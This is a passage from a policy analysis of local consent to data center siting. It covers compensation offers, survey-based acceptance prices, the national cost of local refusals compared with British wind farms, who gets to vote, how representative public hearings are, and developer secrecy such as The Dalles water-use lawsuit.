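Wheeler puts much of the blame on how the law set up the bargaining. A developer chose a site and then approached the town, which could discuss the terms but had no say in whether the state needed the plant or whether another site would be better. The law was based on the assumption that residents mainly wanted to know how much they would get. Many wanted to know why the plant was coming to their town at all, and they had begun to organize against it before they had an offer to consider.

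The threat of arbitration gave a town another reason to fight, because agreeing to negotiate moved it closer to hosting the plant, perhaps for much less compensation than it wanted.

The rival explanation is that residents wanted more compensation than the plants' owners could afford, so no change in procedure could have produced a deal.

Two comparisons suggest that both explanations are partly right. Wisconsin adopted a similar negotiation and arbitration system for landfills in the early 1980s, and it produced dozens of agreements. Bargaining backed by an arbitrator can therefore work when people fear the facility less. In Alberta, Canada, the provincial government looked for communities that would volunteer to host a hazardous waste plant and let them drop out. In 1982, 79% of voters in the small town of Swan Hills approved one there, and it opened in 1987. So the benefits were enough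 to win consent for that kind of plant in at least one place, under a voluntary process. But Swan Hills is a remote oil town that wanted new employers, and crowded Massachusetts may not have had a town like it.

### Hosts that said yes

Many American towns and counties accept large landfills in return for a host fee, usually a set amount per ton of waste, so a community that takes more waste receives more money. In *Host Community Compensation and Municipal Solid Waste Landfills* (2004), Jenkins, Maguire and Morgan examined 104 of the country's largest private landfills. Communities received more when their citizens took part in the negotiations, when the community had hosted a landfill before and when it knew that other hosts were getting high fees.

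Host fees show that communities do accept unwanted facilities in exchange for money on a large scale. But researchers can't tell from operating landfills how often such offers work, because that sample leaves out the projects that towns turned down.

Finland and Sweden found municipalities willing to host spent reactor fuel, the most dangerous type of nuclear waste. Finnish law gives a municipality an absolute veto over a nuclear facility. In January 2000, the council of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors, voted 20 to 7 to accept a repository. The waste company, Posiva, had agreed to lease a historic manor from Eurajoki and to lend the municipality money for a new home for the elderly. Eurajoki could also expect years of property tax from the site.

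In Sweden, two municipalities that already had nuclear plants, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, were competing to host the nuclear waste repository. In 2009, before the waste company announced its choice, it and the reactor owners agreed to spend up to 2 billion kronor on local development in the two places, with three-quarters going to the one that was not chosen. The company picked Östhammar, and in 2020 the council there voted 38 to 7 in favor of the repository.

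Östhammar can't have said yes to get that money, since losing would have brought it three times as much. The loser's share was larger because the winner would gain jobs and investment from the repository itself. The split also meant that neither municipality had to choose between its judgment about safety and a large payment.

Earlier refusals probably helped too. In referendums in 1995 and 1997, voters in the northern Swedish municipalities of Storuman and Malå rejected further work on a repository, and the company left both places. Residents of Östhammar therefore had good evidence that they could take part in the studies and still say no later.

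The payments alone do not explain these decisions. Both hosts had had nuclear plants for decades, many residents worked at them, and some waste was already on site. The closest equivalent for data centers is a place like Umatilla, which already depends on the industry, while a farming county that has never had a data center is more like Storuman.

### The price Americans put on a data center

In the University of Virginia's June 2026 survey of more than 3,200 American adults, researchers asked the 2,642 who did not support a local data center to imagine that a technology company was negotiating with their local government over a one-time tax rebate for all residents. Respondents then said how large the rebate would have to be for them to support the project.

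The UVA National Security Institute reports that the median answer was $10,000. It rose with household income, from $10,000 for people earning under $75,000 to $25,000 for the middle group and $50,000 for those earning more than $150,000. An economist would expect this pattern, since an extra $10,000 matters less to richer people. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, which implies about 24,000 residents.

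Neither the $240 million nor any other realistic sum would win unanimous consent, because half of the people who don't support a data center would want more than $10,000, including the 22% who wanted over $1 million. But a developer could win a referendum with less than $10,000 each. About 18% of the sample already supported a data center, so the developer would need only another 32% of residents, or about two-fifths of the rest.

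*Data Center Public Sentiment*, which appears to be an interim analysis of the same survey, gives a rough idea of that lower price. The median of the survey's first 2,523 responses was $5,000, counting existing supporters as wanting $0. Paying that to everyone in the median-sized county would cost $120 million. Neither calculation allows for the possibility that the payment might lead some existing supporters to withdraw their support.

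The question was optional, and some people treated it loosely. In the interim analysis, 141 people named a price above $1 billion. One typed a number with 308 zeros, and another asked for minus $1. These answers are better read as refusals than as prices. Even serious respondents had no reason to name the lowest sum they would accept, because they could ask for more without any risk that a company would withdraw an offer.

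Whether a developer could afford to pay each resident $10,000 depends almost entirely on how many residents there are. The table shows what the payments would cost for a project as large as Applied Digital's $3 billion data center in Harwood.

| Host | Residents | Cost of $10,000 each | Share of a $3 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harwood, North Dakota | 940 | $9.4 million | 0.3% |
| Median-sized county | 24,000 | $240 million | 8% |
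| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 137,000 | $1.37 billion | 46% |

A company building in a very small town could pay the median price with little effect on its budget. In a median-sized county, the payment would be a serious expense, though perhaps still worthwhile for a site with a rare grid connection. *How do data centers benefit the state's economy?*, a summary of findings by Virginia's legislative audit commission, puts data center investment in that state at $24 billion in one year. Ten percent of that would pay $10,000 each to 240,000 of the state's nearly nine million people.

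Actual offers are usually much smaller. The Cedar Rapids payments described earlier are worth about $80 per resident in today's money. NetChoice's *Data Centers Help Local Communities* (2026) lists an Amazon contribution of more than $7 million to Montgomery County, Missouri, or roughly $600 for each of its approximately 11,000 residents. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, presumably chose good examples.

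It also credits Amazon with "more than $15 million in direct annual payments" to schools in Marysville, Ohio, for 15 years, which could mean $15 million a year or $15 million in total. The commitment is worth about $156 million today if the amount is yearly, which would make it one of the few offers on the scale of the Virginia survey, but about $10 million if it is the total. A town comparing itself with Marysville would need to see the contract to know which figure is right.

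Tax revenue from data centers can be worth far more than these payments. NetChoice estimates that without data centers, a typical homeowner in Loudoun County, Virginia, would pay about $5,800 more in property tax each year for the same services. Two years of those savings would exceed the $10,000 rebate. Redfin (2026) found that education spending nearly doubled over a decade in Loudoun and neighboring Prince William County.

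The tax revenue hasn't made northern Virginia eager for more data centers. Zhang and Siddiki report in *Data centers' neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that residents who have lived with data centers for years are resisting new ones. In 2023, 69% of Virginia voters said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, and The Spokesman-Review describes a striking drop since then. The statewide figure is weak evidence about Loudoun, because most Virginians get no property tax from Loudoun's data centers. But a Loudoun resident who already has the lower tax rate might reasonably think that the existing data centers do enough for the budget and that another would mostly add noise and power lines.

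### What people accept in practice

All of the prices above come from people who knew their answers would have no effect. There are fewer real decisions, and so far they are hard to interpret. Jay and Harwood both approved data centers, but neither held a vote on a specific payment, so we can't tell whether money, jobs or the lack of other prospects persuaded them.

The ballot questions of November 2026 don't show whether compensation wins consent either, because voters couldn't vote for a particular project with a particular rebate. A council could run a much better test by putting a signed offer on the ballot, with the sum for each household and the noise limit written into the question.

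Until somebody does that, surveys that compare different terms are the most useful, because a respondent who exaggerates will probably exaggerate about all of them.

### Bills, noise and rules

People may care more about avoiding a new cost than about receiving a check. In a poll reported in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, support for a local data center halved if it would add $10 to monthly energy bills. At $25 a month, 48% of those originally open to a project opposed it. A $10 monthly increase is worth about $1,500 to a household over 20 years, far less than the rebates people asked for in the Virginia survey.

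The energy question measured how quickly supporters leave and the rebate question measured what opponents want, so the two results mostly describe different people. A guarantee on bills might therefore do more to keep existing supporters than to win new ones. It might do some of both, since *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoria softened when companies committed to pay for related electricity costs and reduce local environmental harm.

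People consider more than their bills. The Salata Institute reports that when researchers compared several influences on opinion at once, the perceived quality of life in the community mattered nearly three times as much as any other. Stephen Ansolabehere, one of the researchers, said people are asking what a data center "will feel like to live next to". Unlike a payment, quieter equipment or a wider buffer can change that.

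For some people, consent depends on AI safety rules rather than on anything about the site. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes a June poll of 1,007 likely voters. When the question described a data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep it out of their community and 21% would allow it. When the question included AI safety rules, opposition fell to 38% and a majority were in favor. The institute campaigns for such rules, and the first description may have made the data center sound unusually reckless. Even so, a 19-point fall is large for an offer that includes no money, and it suggests that some opposition to AI is conditional. A town can't regulate AI models, though, so a developer could make this offer credibly only if the company using the servers accepted binding rules.

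Researchers have begun to test the form of payment more directly. The UVA National Security Institute ran a randomized experiment with four conditions, measuring opinions before and after, to learn which kinds of investment the public would prefer from a data center company. Participants didn't have to name a price, so answers like $1 billion couldn't distort the results. *Public acceptance of data centers in South Korea* (Yang and Woo, 2026) describes a survey of about 1,000 people, designed to estimate the compensation residents would require and to examine shared benefits such as libraries, recreation centers and heating for nearby buildings from the servers' waste heat.

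Waste heat differs from most other benefits because only a nearby data center can provide it. A park or a check could come from any employer or from the government, so residents may see it as compensation for putting up with the building. But free or cheap heat is of little use in a hot climate or in a rural county where homes are far apart.

### When the offer comes and who makes it

The order of events seems to matter at least as much as the amount offered. Sweden settled its payments before choosing a site, and Alberta asked for volunteers first, while developers in Massachusetts arrived with a site already picked. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody has randomly assigned towns to these procedures. A plausible explanation is that residents can weigh an offer alongside other facts if it comes before the town has committed itself. The same offer made after months of protest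 looks like an attempt to buy off the opponents, and it gives them reason to think that protesting brings money.

Data center developers often make consent harder to win by negotiating in secret. Residents who learn about a project and its community fund on the same evening may conclude that their council agreed to the project in exchange for the money without asking them.

People also judge an offer by who makes it. Cole reports that respondents' willingness to accept a warehouse, landfill, nuclear plant or data center depended largely on the benefits they expected for their town. This suggests that payment could help developers win consent, although people who already like a facility may be more optimistic about its benefits. But the same respondents distrusted data center developers the most. A company with that reputation would get more for its money by paying a large part up front than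 by promising a bigger total.

In Germany, who operates a data center can matter more to people than some of its costs. Heering and Voeten (2025), in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, asked Germans to choose between hypothetical data centers that differed in several respects. People strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this effect was large even compared with that of substantial electricity price increases. Reminding people of the case for digital independence barely raised support for building more data centers. Heering and Voeten did not test payments to hosts, but their results suggest that an American company in Germany might have to offer considerably more than a German one for the same building.

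## What a local refusal costs everyone else

If a town refuses a data center whatever the terms, how much other people lose depends on what the developer does next. It may build somewhere else, build in the same place later, or give up. News reports often quote the full price of a refused project, as though the developer always gave up.

The table below covers two versions of the facility from the earlier examples, one with a net benefit of $70 million and one with a net harm of $20 million. It assumes that a similar town is available where building costs $5 million more, and that a year's delay reduces a project's gains and losses by a tenth.

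| What happens after the refusal | Good project | Harmful project |
|---|---|---|
| It moves to a similar town | Country loses $5 million | Country loses $5 million |
| It goes ahead in the same town a year later | Country loses $7 million | Country gains $2 million |
| Nobody ever builds it | Country loses $70 million | Country gains $20 million |

If 60% of refused good projects move to another site, 30% open a year late and 10% never open, the average refusal costs the country about $12 million. More than half of that comes from the 10% that never open. Moving a project can even help the country if the new site has fewer neighbors.

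### Whether early restrictions stop construction

Miklian compared 898 data center projects whose announcement month he could establish. For 110 of them, a local government in the same county adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. By October 2026, construction had started on 18 of those 110 (16%) and on 370 of the other 788 (47%).

Most of that gap probably comes from timing. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so those had at most ten months to break ground, while many of the others had years. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to 7.9. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2 points more, so early restrictions may stop a lot of construction or may not stop any.

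The difference in cancellations is larger. Developers canceled 24 of the 110 projects (22%), compared with 71 of the other 788 (9%). But of those 24 cancellations, ten came before the county's first restriction, six came in the same month, and only eight clearly came afterward. Some of the developers in those eight cases may have lacked financing or a grid connection.

Matching projects to restrictions by county also makes the result less precise, because a city's pause doesn't apply to projects outside the city. Independence, Missouri, exempted a data center that the company Nebius already had under review, yet that project is one of the 110. Without it, the gap is 8.8 points, and the interval still includes zero.

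Miklian's abstract goes further and presents the study as showing where and why projects succeed or get shelved. It also says that those who resisted successfully most often acted within six months of a project's announcement. The data do show that counties are most likely to adopt a first restriction in those months, but they don't show whether the restrictions stop projects.

Among the 110 projects, construction starts differed more clearly by whether a protest had been recorded in the county before the restriction. Construction had started on 17 of 71 projects where residents had already protested, but on only one of 39 where no earlier protest was recorded. The adjusted difference is about 19 percentage points, with an interval of 7 to 31. Miklian had expected the opposite, that protest would make restrictions more effective. He suggests that residents often organize in response to a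 permit application, and that a pause on new applications then comes too late to stop the project. The 39 projects may also have been less advanced to begin with.

### Where refused projects go

A project that one county records as canceled may reappear in another as a new proposal. Miklian writes that following a developer's later proposals would show where the project goes next and who ends up hosting it. His own comparison doesn't follow them, and he says that telling moved projects from abandoned ones will take longer follow-up.

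*AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports that Amazon withdrew from Project Blue in Tucson, Arizona, over local concerns about water for cooling. To work out how much that harmed the country, a researcher would have to learn whether Amazon installed the same servers elsewhere and, if so, how much later and at what extra expense. Code names like "Project Blue" make this harder to trace.

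Some refusals don't stop the project. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune (2026).

Clark and Halsey think refusals are a minor concern for the biggest operators, who would rather expand existing campuses than look for new sites. Refusals mostly affect smaller companies, and even they have more options if their customers don't need very fast responses. The US Navy, for example, has invited bids to put data centers on its bases.

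If Clark and Halsey are right, much of the computing capacity that towns refuse still gets built elsewhere. But it may get built near people who already live beside a data center, so a refusal by a county without one could add to the noise and power lines in a county that has them. A national total wouldn't show that burden because it falls on a few streets.

### What the $198 billion total counts

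By October 2026, news outlets were reporting that opposition had stalled 120 projects worth $198 billion (for example, Money Talks News, *Across the US, Local Revolts Grow as AI Data Center Boom Expands*, 2026). Those figures match the sum of two quarterly totals from Data Center Watch, a research initiative of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) gives at least 75 projects and about $130 billion for the first quarter, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports its second-quarter total as 45 projects and $68 billion.

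Two other organizations count data center cancellations. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of public records and financial information by its research arm, Heatmap Pro. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the climate company Relae counted 16 projects stopped by opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion.

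| Who counts | Period | What counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | First half of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 120 | $198 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Canceled | 25 | Power demand of 4.7 gigawatts |
| Heatmap Pro | 2026, to early October | Canceled | Not listed here | Over $260 billion |
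| Relae | Third quarter of 2026 | Stopped by opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

These totals are hard to reconcile. Johnson gives Relae's total for projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million, presumably a slip for $271 billion. Heatmap Pro's total for cancellations in 2026 alone is almost as large, so the two organizations must differ on which projects they include or how they value them.

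"Blocked or delayed" also combines outcomes with very different costs. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones over two years. If the same split held in the first half of 2026, only about $56 billion of the $198 billion was blocked.

Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, and its public summary for the first quarter gives only totals. Readers of the summary therefore can't check whether a project delayed in the winter is counted again in the spring, or whether the group removes a blocked project from its totals once the developer builds elsewhere.

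Developers often pursue several sites at once, which can inflate counts of blocked investment. Suppose a company wants to build one $10 billion campus and applies in three counties. If two refuse and the third accepts, adding up the refusals would give $20 billion of blocked investment, even though the company still built its campus.

When a project is abandoned, the country loses its net benefit rather than the full planned spending, because a company that doesn't build a $10 billion campus still has the $10 billion. Suppose $56 billion of projects were blocked, half of that investment moved to other sites at little extra cost, and each dollar invested would have produced ten cents of net benefit. The permanent loss would be about $2.8 billion, plus the cost of any delays. The ten cents is only an assumption, and the figure would be negative for a harmful project.

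### What refusals cost in British wind power

Economists have measured the cost of local refusals much better for wind and solar farms than for data centers. Jarvis (2025), in *The Economic Costs of NIMBYism*, used a British government database of planning applications, including rejected ones, for roughly 4,000 wind and solar projects proposed in the United Kingdom since 1990. Planning authorities initially approved 73% of the solar projects but only 41% of the wind projects.

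For each project, Jarvis estimated the value of the electricity and the avoided pollution, then subtracted the cost of building and running the project and the fall in nearby property values. Wind farms larger than 10 megawatts lowered the value of homes within 4 kilometers by 8% to 10% if the turbines were visible from them. Solar farms had no clear effect on home values.

Local officials paid more attention to these property losses than to benefits elsewhere, especially in wealthy areas. There, an extra £10 million in losses cut a wind farm's chance of approval by 2.4 percentage points. Producing more valuable electricity did not raise a wind farm's chance of approval.

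Jarvis then asked how much better the country could have done by choosing different projects from those that developers had proposed.

| Which projects go ahead | Lifetime output (terawatt-hours) | Cost of building and running them | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those actually built | 2,904 | £142 billion | £9 billion |
| The best in each local area, in any year | 2,904 | £115 billion | £35 billion |
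| The best in the whole country, with the same output each year | 2,904 | £107 billion | £47 billion |
| Every project worth building | 4,509 | £171 billion | £64 billion |

Choosing better projects within each local area would have added £26 billion in net benefit, equal to 18% of what the actual projects cost. Choosing across the whole country would have added £38 billion, or 26%. Approving every worthwhile project would have produced 55% more electricity, or 45% more after allowing for the lower power prices that the extra supply would bring. Planning authorities had refused most of the worthwhile projects that were never built.

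Jarvis thinks local opposition was a significant cause of the 18%, though not the only one, because objections were more common where property losses were larger, and approval was less likely where there were more objections. He also considers poor coordination between local governments and officials' lack of expertise, and he can't say how much each cause contributed. Part of the 18% may also come from replacing early projects with later ones, since wind and solar became much cheaper over the period.

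His results also support paying the neighbors. A simple scheme that covered most affected households' losses would cost developers of worthwhile wind farms about £6,500 per megawatt per year on average. Scottish developers with voluntary community funds typically pay £2,000 to £4,000 per megawatt, mostly as grants to local organizations rather than to the households that lose.

The percentages don't apply to data centers. A turbine produces much more power on a windy hill than in a sheltered valley, so a developer who is refused the hill loses output by moving to the valley. A server does the same work anywhere with enough power and a good fiber connection. A refused data center should therefore usually lose less by moving than a refused wind farm.

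British councils also had less to gain from approving wind farms, because the taxes historically went to the central government. An American county can often keep millions of dollars a year in taxes from a data center, so a council that turns one down has at least weighed a large local benefit against the local harm.

Outside the host area, a new wind farm tends to lower wholesale electricity prices and displace fossil fuels, whereas a new data center adds to demand for electricity and fossil fuels. If a refusal sent a data center out of the PJM region, households across PJM might save money. Jarvis could value each wind farm's output using market prices and official figures for pollution damage, but anyone repeating his study for data centers would first have to decide what the computing is worth.

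### What one more site is worth

An extra approved site adds little if something other than land is holding back construction. Suppose a region has ten approved sites but can supply power to only six of them in the next three years. Refusing one of the four sites without power wouldn't reduce construction in that time, but refusing one of the six could waste a scarce grid connection unless the utility can redirect the power to another site.

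Clark and Halsey argue that grid connections, not local approval, are the main bottleneck for large operators. They wrote in February 2026, before most of the year's restrictions, and they don't compare the size of the two bottlenecks. Estimates in gigawatts give a rough comparison. The projects canceled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects developers could be short of 32 gigawatts of power by 2028. That is about seven times as much, although cancellations have risen sharply since 2025.

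Construction has continued despite both problems. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cited a February forecast that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and opposition. The research firm SemiAnalysis agrees that there are delays and cancellations but found other sites on schedule. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* also acknowledges bans and cancellations but reports that construction starts are still rising sharply. EconoTimes reports that most projects planned for 2027 are already progressing and that those planned for 2028 or later are more exposed to new rules. If the refusals of 2026 reduce the country's computing capacity, the shortfall may not appear for a year or more.

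Falling AI costs shorten the delay caused by refusing a data center, but they don't make the missing servers worthless. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the computing needed for each task fell that fast, a country with 5% less capacity would match its rival's current output in about a week. But the rival would also improve during that week and would still be doing about 5% more work. The missing servers may even become more valuable as AI gets cheaper, because each server can do more useful work and people find more uses for AI.

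Progress in AI depends on more than the number of data centers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent gains in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. If a one-gigawatt campus ran 700,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days.

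Refusing a single campus is therefore unlikely to prevent an American company from training a leading model. Total computing capacity still matters a great deal, since companies need it to serve customers and run the experiments that produce better algorithms. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### If slowing AI is a gain

People who expect AI to do more harm than good don't accept that the $100 million gain to users makes the good version of the facility worthwhile. Someone who thinks the extra computing would do $90 million of damage to society, for instance through lost jobs or dangerous accidents, would see a $20 million net loss instead of a $70 million net benefit, and would therefore count it as a $20 million gain if nobody ever built the project.

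Some campaigners already count stalled projects this way. BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled* summarizes a Guardian opinion piece by Adam McKay, director of the climate satire *Don't Look Up*, and Philip Eubanks, who runs the Climate Emergency Fund. They say communities are winning these fights, and the fund has put half its money into local groups.

This view gives people a reason to welcome a refusal only if it reduces or delays the total amount of computing. Moving a data center to the next county does neither, and for a climate campaigner the move could make things worse if the new site draws on a dirtier grid. The evidence that data centers can move easily therefore weakens both supporters' claims about how much a single refusal harms the country and AI opponents' claims about how much it helps.

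Many refusals together could still slow the industry by making every site slower and more expensive to secure. Opponents who worry about AI accidents could argue that even a short delay is worth having if governments and researchers use it to make AI safer. Supporters can reply that computing might move to countries with weaker rules. They can also argue that a shortage of sites would hold back medical research along with other uses of AI, since a town that refuses a data center has no say over which uses get the remaining servers.

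These disagreements are too large for a siting study to settle by measuring noise, taxes and electricity bills more carefully. An analyst who reports the national cost of a refusal has to assume some value for the computing, and should state that value so that readers who reject it can redo the calculation with their own.

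## Who can consent for a community, and when consent is fair

Someone has to approve or reject each data center site, however valuable the computing is. People in the same community would gain and lose very different amounts, so whether the community uses a right to refuse can depend entirely on which of them get a vote.

### Where to draw the boundary

Suppose a data center would cost each of the 300 nearest households $30,000 in noise and lower house prices. The other 4,700 households in the town would each be $2,000 better off because of lower taxes. The 100,000 households that the local utility serves outside the town would each pay $150 more for electricity over the life of the project. The other two million households in the state would each gain $20 from state taxes on the data center. Every household votes for its own interests.

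| Who votes | In favor | Against | Result | Total gain or loss for these voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 300 nearest households | 0 | 300 | Rejected | −$9 million |
| The whole town | 4,700 | 300 | Approved | +$0.4 million |
| All of the utility's customers | 4,700 | 100,300 | Rejected | −$14.6 million |
| The whole state | 2,004,700 | 100,300 | Approved | +$25.4 million |

Each wider boundary reverses the result, although the project never changes.

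Letting the 300 nearest households decide protects them best, but it also lets them block a project that would leave the state $25.4 million better off. If the town decides, the other 4,700 households can outvote them. Compensating the 300 in full would take $9 million of the $9.4 million that the rest of the town gains, so the majority has little reason to offer it.

Unlike voters in a referendum, a county board can study a proposal and bargain over its terms. But the people living nearest the site may be a small part of one member's district, and board members sometimes know little more than residents do. The commission in Box Elder County, Utah, approved Project Stratos, but according to Darbro, commissioners said they received details of the energy project in the "last hour". About 6,000 people signed a letter opposing it, and residents began seeking a referendum.

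Utility customers rarely get a say over a data center's site, and a large-load tariff would usually help them more than a vote. If the data center paid the extra $15 million itself, the 100,000 households outside the town would have no reason to reject it. The nearest households have a stronger claim to a say in the decision because a tariff wouldn't stop the noise.

A state includes most of the winners and losers, though not the households in other states that pay higher capacity prices. States that override local vetoes are in effect treating the whole state as the community that must consent. But a statewide majority, like the county majority described earlier, can approve a project that does more harm than good. The project considered here would win by the same margin even if the 300 nearest households stood to lose $300,000 each.

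A town could instead require two majorities, one of all its voters and one of the households within, say, half a mile. The developer in the example would have to satisfy at least 151 of the 300 nearest households, so no single holdout could block the deal. But the other 149 could still lose, and they may be the ones who live closest.

The rules about who decides can matter even where public opinion is similar. Caltech reports that Texans and Michiganders support a state ban at similar rates, but that 12 Michigan counties have a ban and only one Texas county does. Texas counties have very little power over land use, which probably explains part of the difference.

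### Do hearings reflect public opinion?

When a council or board makes the decision, it usually learns what residents think at public hearings. In *The Data Center Paradox*, the energy consultant Kenneth Costello (2026) argues that an active minority of opponents can dominate a more passive majority at town meetings and in referendums. There is good evidence that this happens at meetings on new housing.

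*Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) examines planning and zoning meetings on housing projects in 97 cities and towns around Boston. The researchers matched 2,580 speakers to voter records. The speakers averaged about 59 years old, compared with 51 for other registered voters, and 43% were women, compared with 51% of other voters. They had voted in about half of recent elections, nearly twice the rate of other voters. In the town of Arlington, where the researchers could check property records, homeowners were 78% of speakers but 61% of residents.

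Sixty-three percent of comments opposed the proposed housing and 15% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same places voted to keep a state law that lets developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning. The comparison isn't exact, since a person can support that law and still dislike a particular building. But the gap in support is large, at about 40 percentage points. Even in Cambridge, where 80% voted to keep the law, only 40% of comments supported new housing.

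Among people who spoke, older men were no more likely than others to oppose a project. Einstein and colleagues think the meetings were lopsided mainly because the burdens of new housing are concentrated and its benefits are diffuse, which is Olson's argument. Recruiting younger speakers might therefore make the speakers more representative of the town without changing the views the board hears.

Letting people take part remotely doesn't seem to make the speakers at council meetings more representative either. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 California cities. Only about one registered voter in 1,000 spoke at a meeting in a given year. Sixty-two percent of the speakers were non-Hispanic white, compared with 46% of other registered voters. When cities ended remote participation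 after the pandemic, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change.

Local meetings about data centers are much like those about housing. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, used a language model to classify who was speaking, and in what tone, at 1,707 local government meetings that discussed data centers. Positive remarks outnumbered negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points when only officials spoke, but negative remarks outnumbered positive ones by about 60 points when members of the public did most of the talking.

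The language model's labels for officials and members of the public matched the researchers' labels only 74% to 81% of the time. It labeled tone more accurately, mistaking only three of 50 negative passages for positive ones. The study doesn't report the speakers' age, race or homeownership, so it can't show whether they resembled their neighbors. The gap could mean that either the speakers or the officials were unrepresentative.

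Polls suggest that the officials were further from public opinion. A 60-point gap is roughly 80% negative to 20% positive. In the UVA National Security Institute survey, 65% of Americans opposed a data center in their area and about 18% supported one, or 78% to 22% among people with a view. In the Boston housing study, 81% of the comments that took a side were also opposed, but only 44% of voters had wanted to repeal the pro-housing law. So when four-fifths of the speakers at a hearing object, most of the town may or may not agree with them.

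In the data center referendums of November 2026, the restrictive side typically won about three-quarters of the vote, which supports the same conclusion. Costello's argument applies less well to these votes than to hearings. Many people were voting that day anyway, so a silent majority in favor of the projects is unlikely. But a large majority can outvote a few people with a lot at stake, such as a farmer who would have sold the land for millions.

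Unrepresentative hearings may do more harm when a town negotiates terms than when it decides whether to build. Homeowners who dominate a meeting may ask for a guarantee of house values, which does nothing for tenants who will hear the same cooling fans. Residents may not see this as a problem. In a survey of 13,619 people in 57 cities, de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer found that the public preferred to hear from homeowners and longtime residents on housing. Telling people about the inequality made them only slightly more eager to hear from renters.

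### How secrecy weakens consent

Even a representative vote means little if the voters don't know what they are agreeing to. Besides asking officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, data center developers may buy land through a shell company, a legal entity that hides the real buyer's name. They have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. If landowners knew Google was buying, they could demand far more, and a rival might learn where the company plans to expand. But these reasons mostly concern who is buying and at what price, so they don't justify hiding how much water the town would have to supply.

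The best-documented dispute over such secrecy was in The Dalles, a small Oregon city with a large Google campus. In September 2021, Mike Rogoway, a reporter for The Oregonian, asked the city how much water Google used. The city refused to say, calling the figures trade secrets. The county district attorney ordered the city to release them, and the city sued Rogoway and his newspaper to block the release, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (*City of The Dalles v. Rogoway*).

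The city sued shortly before its council was due to vote on a $28.5 million water agreement with Google, which was considering two more data centers. Neither the company nor the city would say how much more water Google needed, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Dalles Sues To Keep Google's Water Use A Secret*. Residents who wanted to comment on the agreement therefore could not judge its most important term.

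After 13 months, the city gave up and agreed to release ten years of data and publish the figures in future, according to The Daily Astorian's *The Dalles settles public records lawsuit over Google's data centers*. Moss (2022) reports in *We Now Know How Much Water Google's Oregon Data Centers Use* that Google's facilities used 355 million gallons in 2021, up from 233 million in 2019. The 2021 total was more than a quarter of all the water used in The Dalles. It works out to almost a million gallons a day, roughly ten times as much as the downtown Minneapolis data center described earlier.

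Google paid more than $100,000 toward the city's case and covered the $53,000 the city owed the newspaper's lawyers, according to WaterWatch's *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*. The mayor told The Oregonian that Google had worried about competitors learning how it cools its servers, and that the city dropped the suit once Google changed its mind, Courthouse News reported. So a city government that was supposed to bargain with Google for its residents spent a year keeping information from them.

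The agreement may still have been a good one, since officials credit data center revenue with holding down a later increase in water rates. But the city lost some of the trust it might have earned because of the secrecy. Google has since said it will no longer treat water use at any of its American data centers as a trade secret, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon's city of The Dalles*. Other companies have not made the same promise as a group, so a town can't assume it will get water-use figures.

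A local government can sign a nondisclosure agreement and still tell residents about a project's effects. Pima County, Arizona, was bound by one when it published answers to common questions about Project Blue's location, noise, traffic, tax revenue and wastewater, according to Issues in Science and Technology. A council could likewise agree to keep a customer's name confidential for a while but refuse to sign anything that covers water, power, noise or tax breaks.

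### How much time residents have

Secrecy also takes away time when residents have the most influence. Miklian found that 33 counties adopted their first data center restriction in the six months starting with the month a project was announced, and nine did so in the next six months. These counts exaggerate the contrast because many projects were announced too recently to have a second six months of data. After correcting for this with monthly rates, a county's chance of adopting its first restriction rose by about 1.8 percentage points a month in the first half-year and about 0.4 points a month in the second.

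These figures show when councils act. They don't prove that acting later is useless, but a restriction passed after the permits are issued may not cover the project that prompted it. A company can therefore shorten the time a council has to refuse a project by announcing it only when most of the paperwork is ready.

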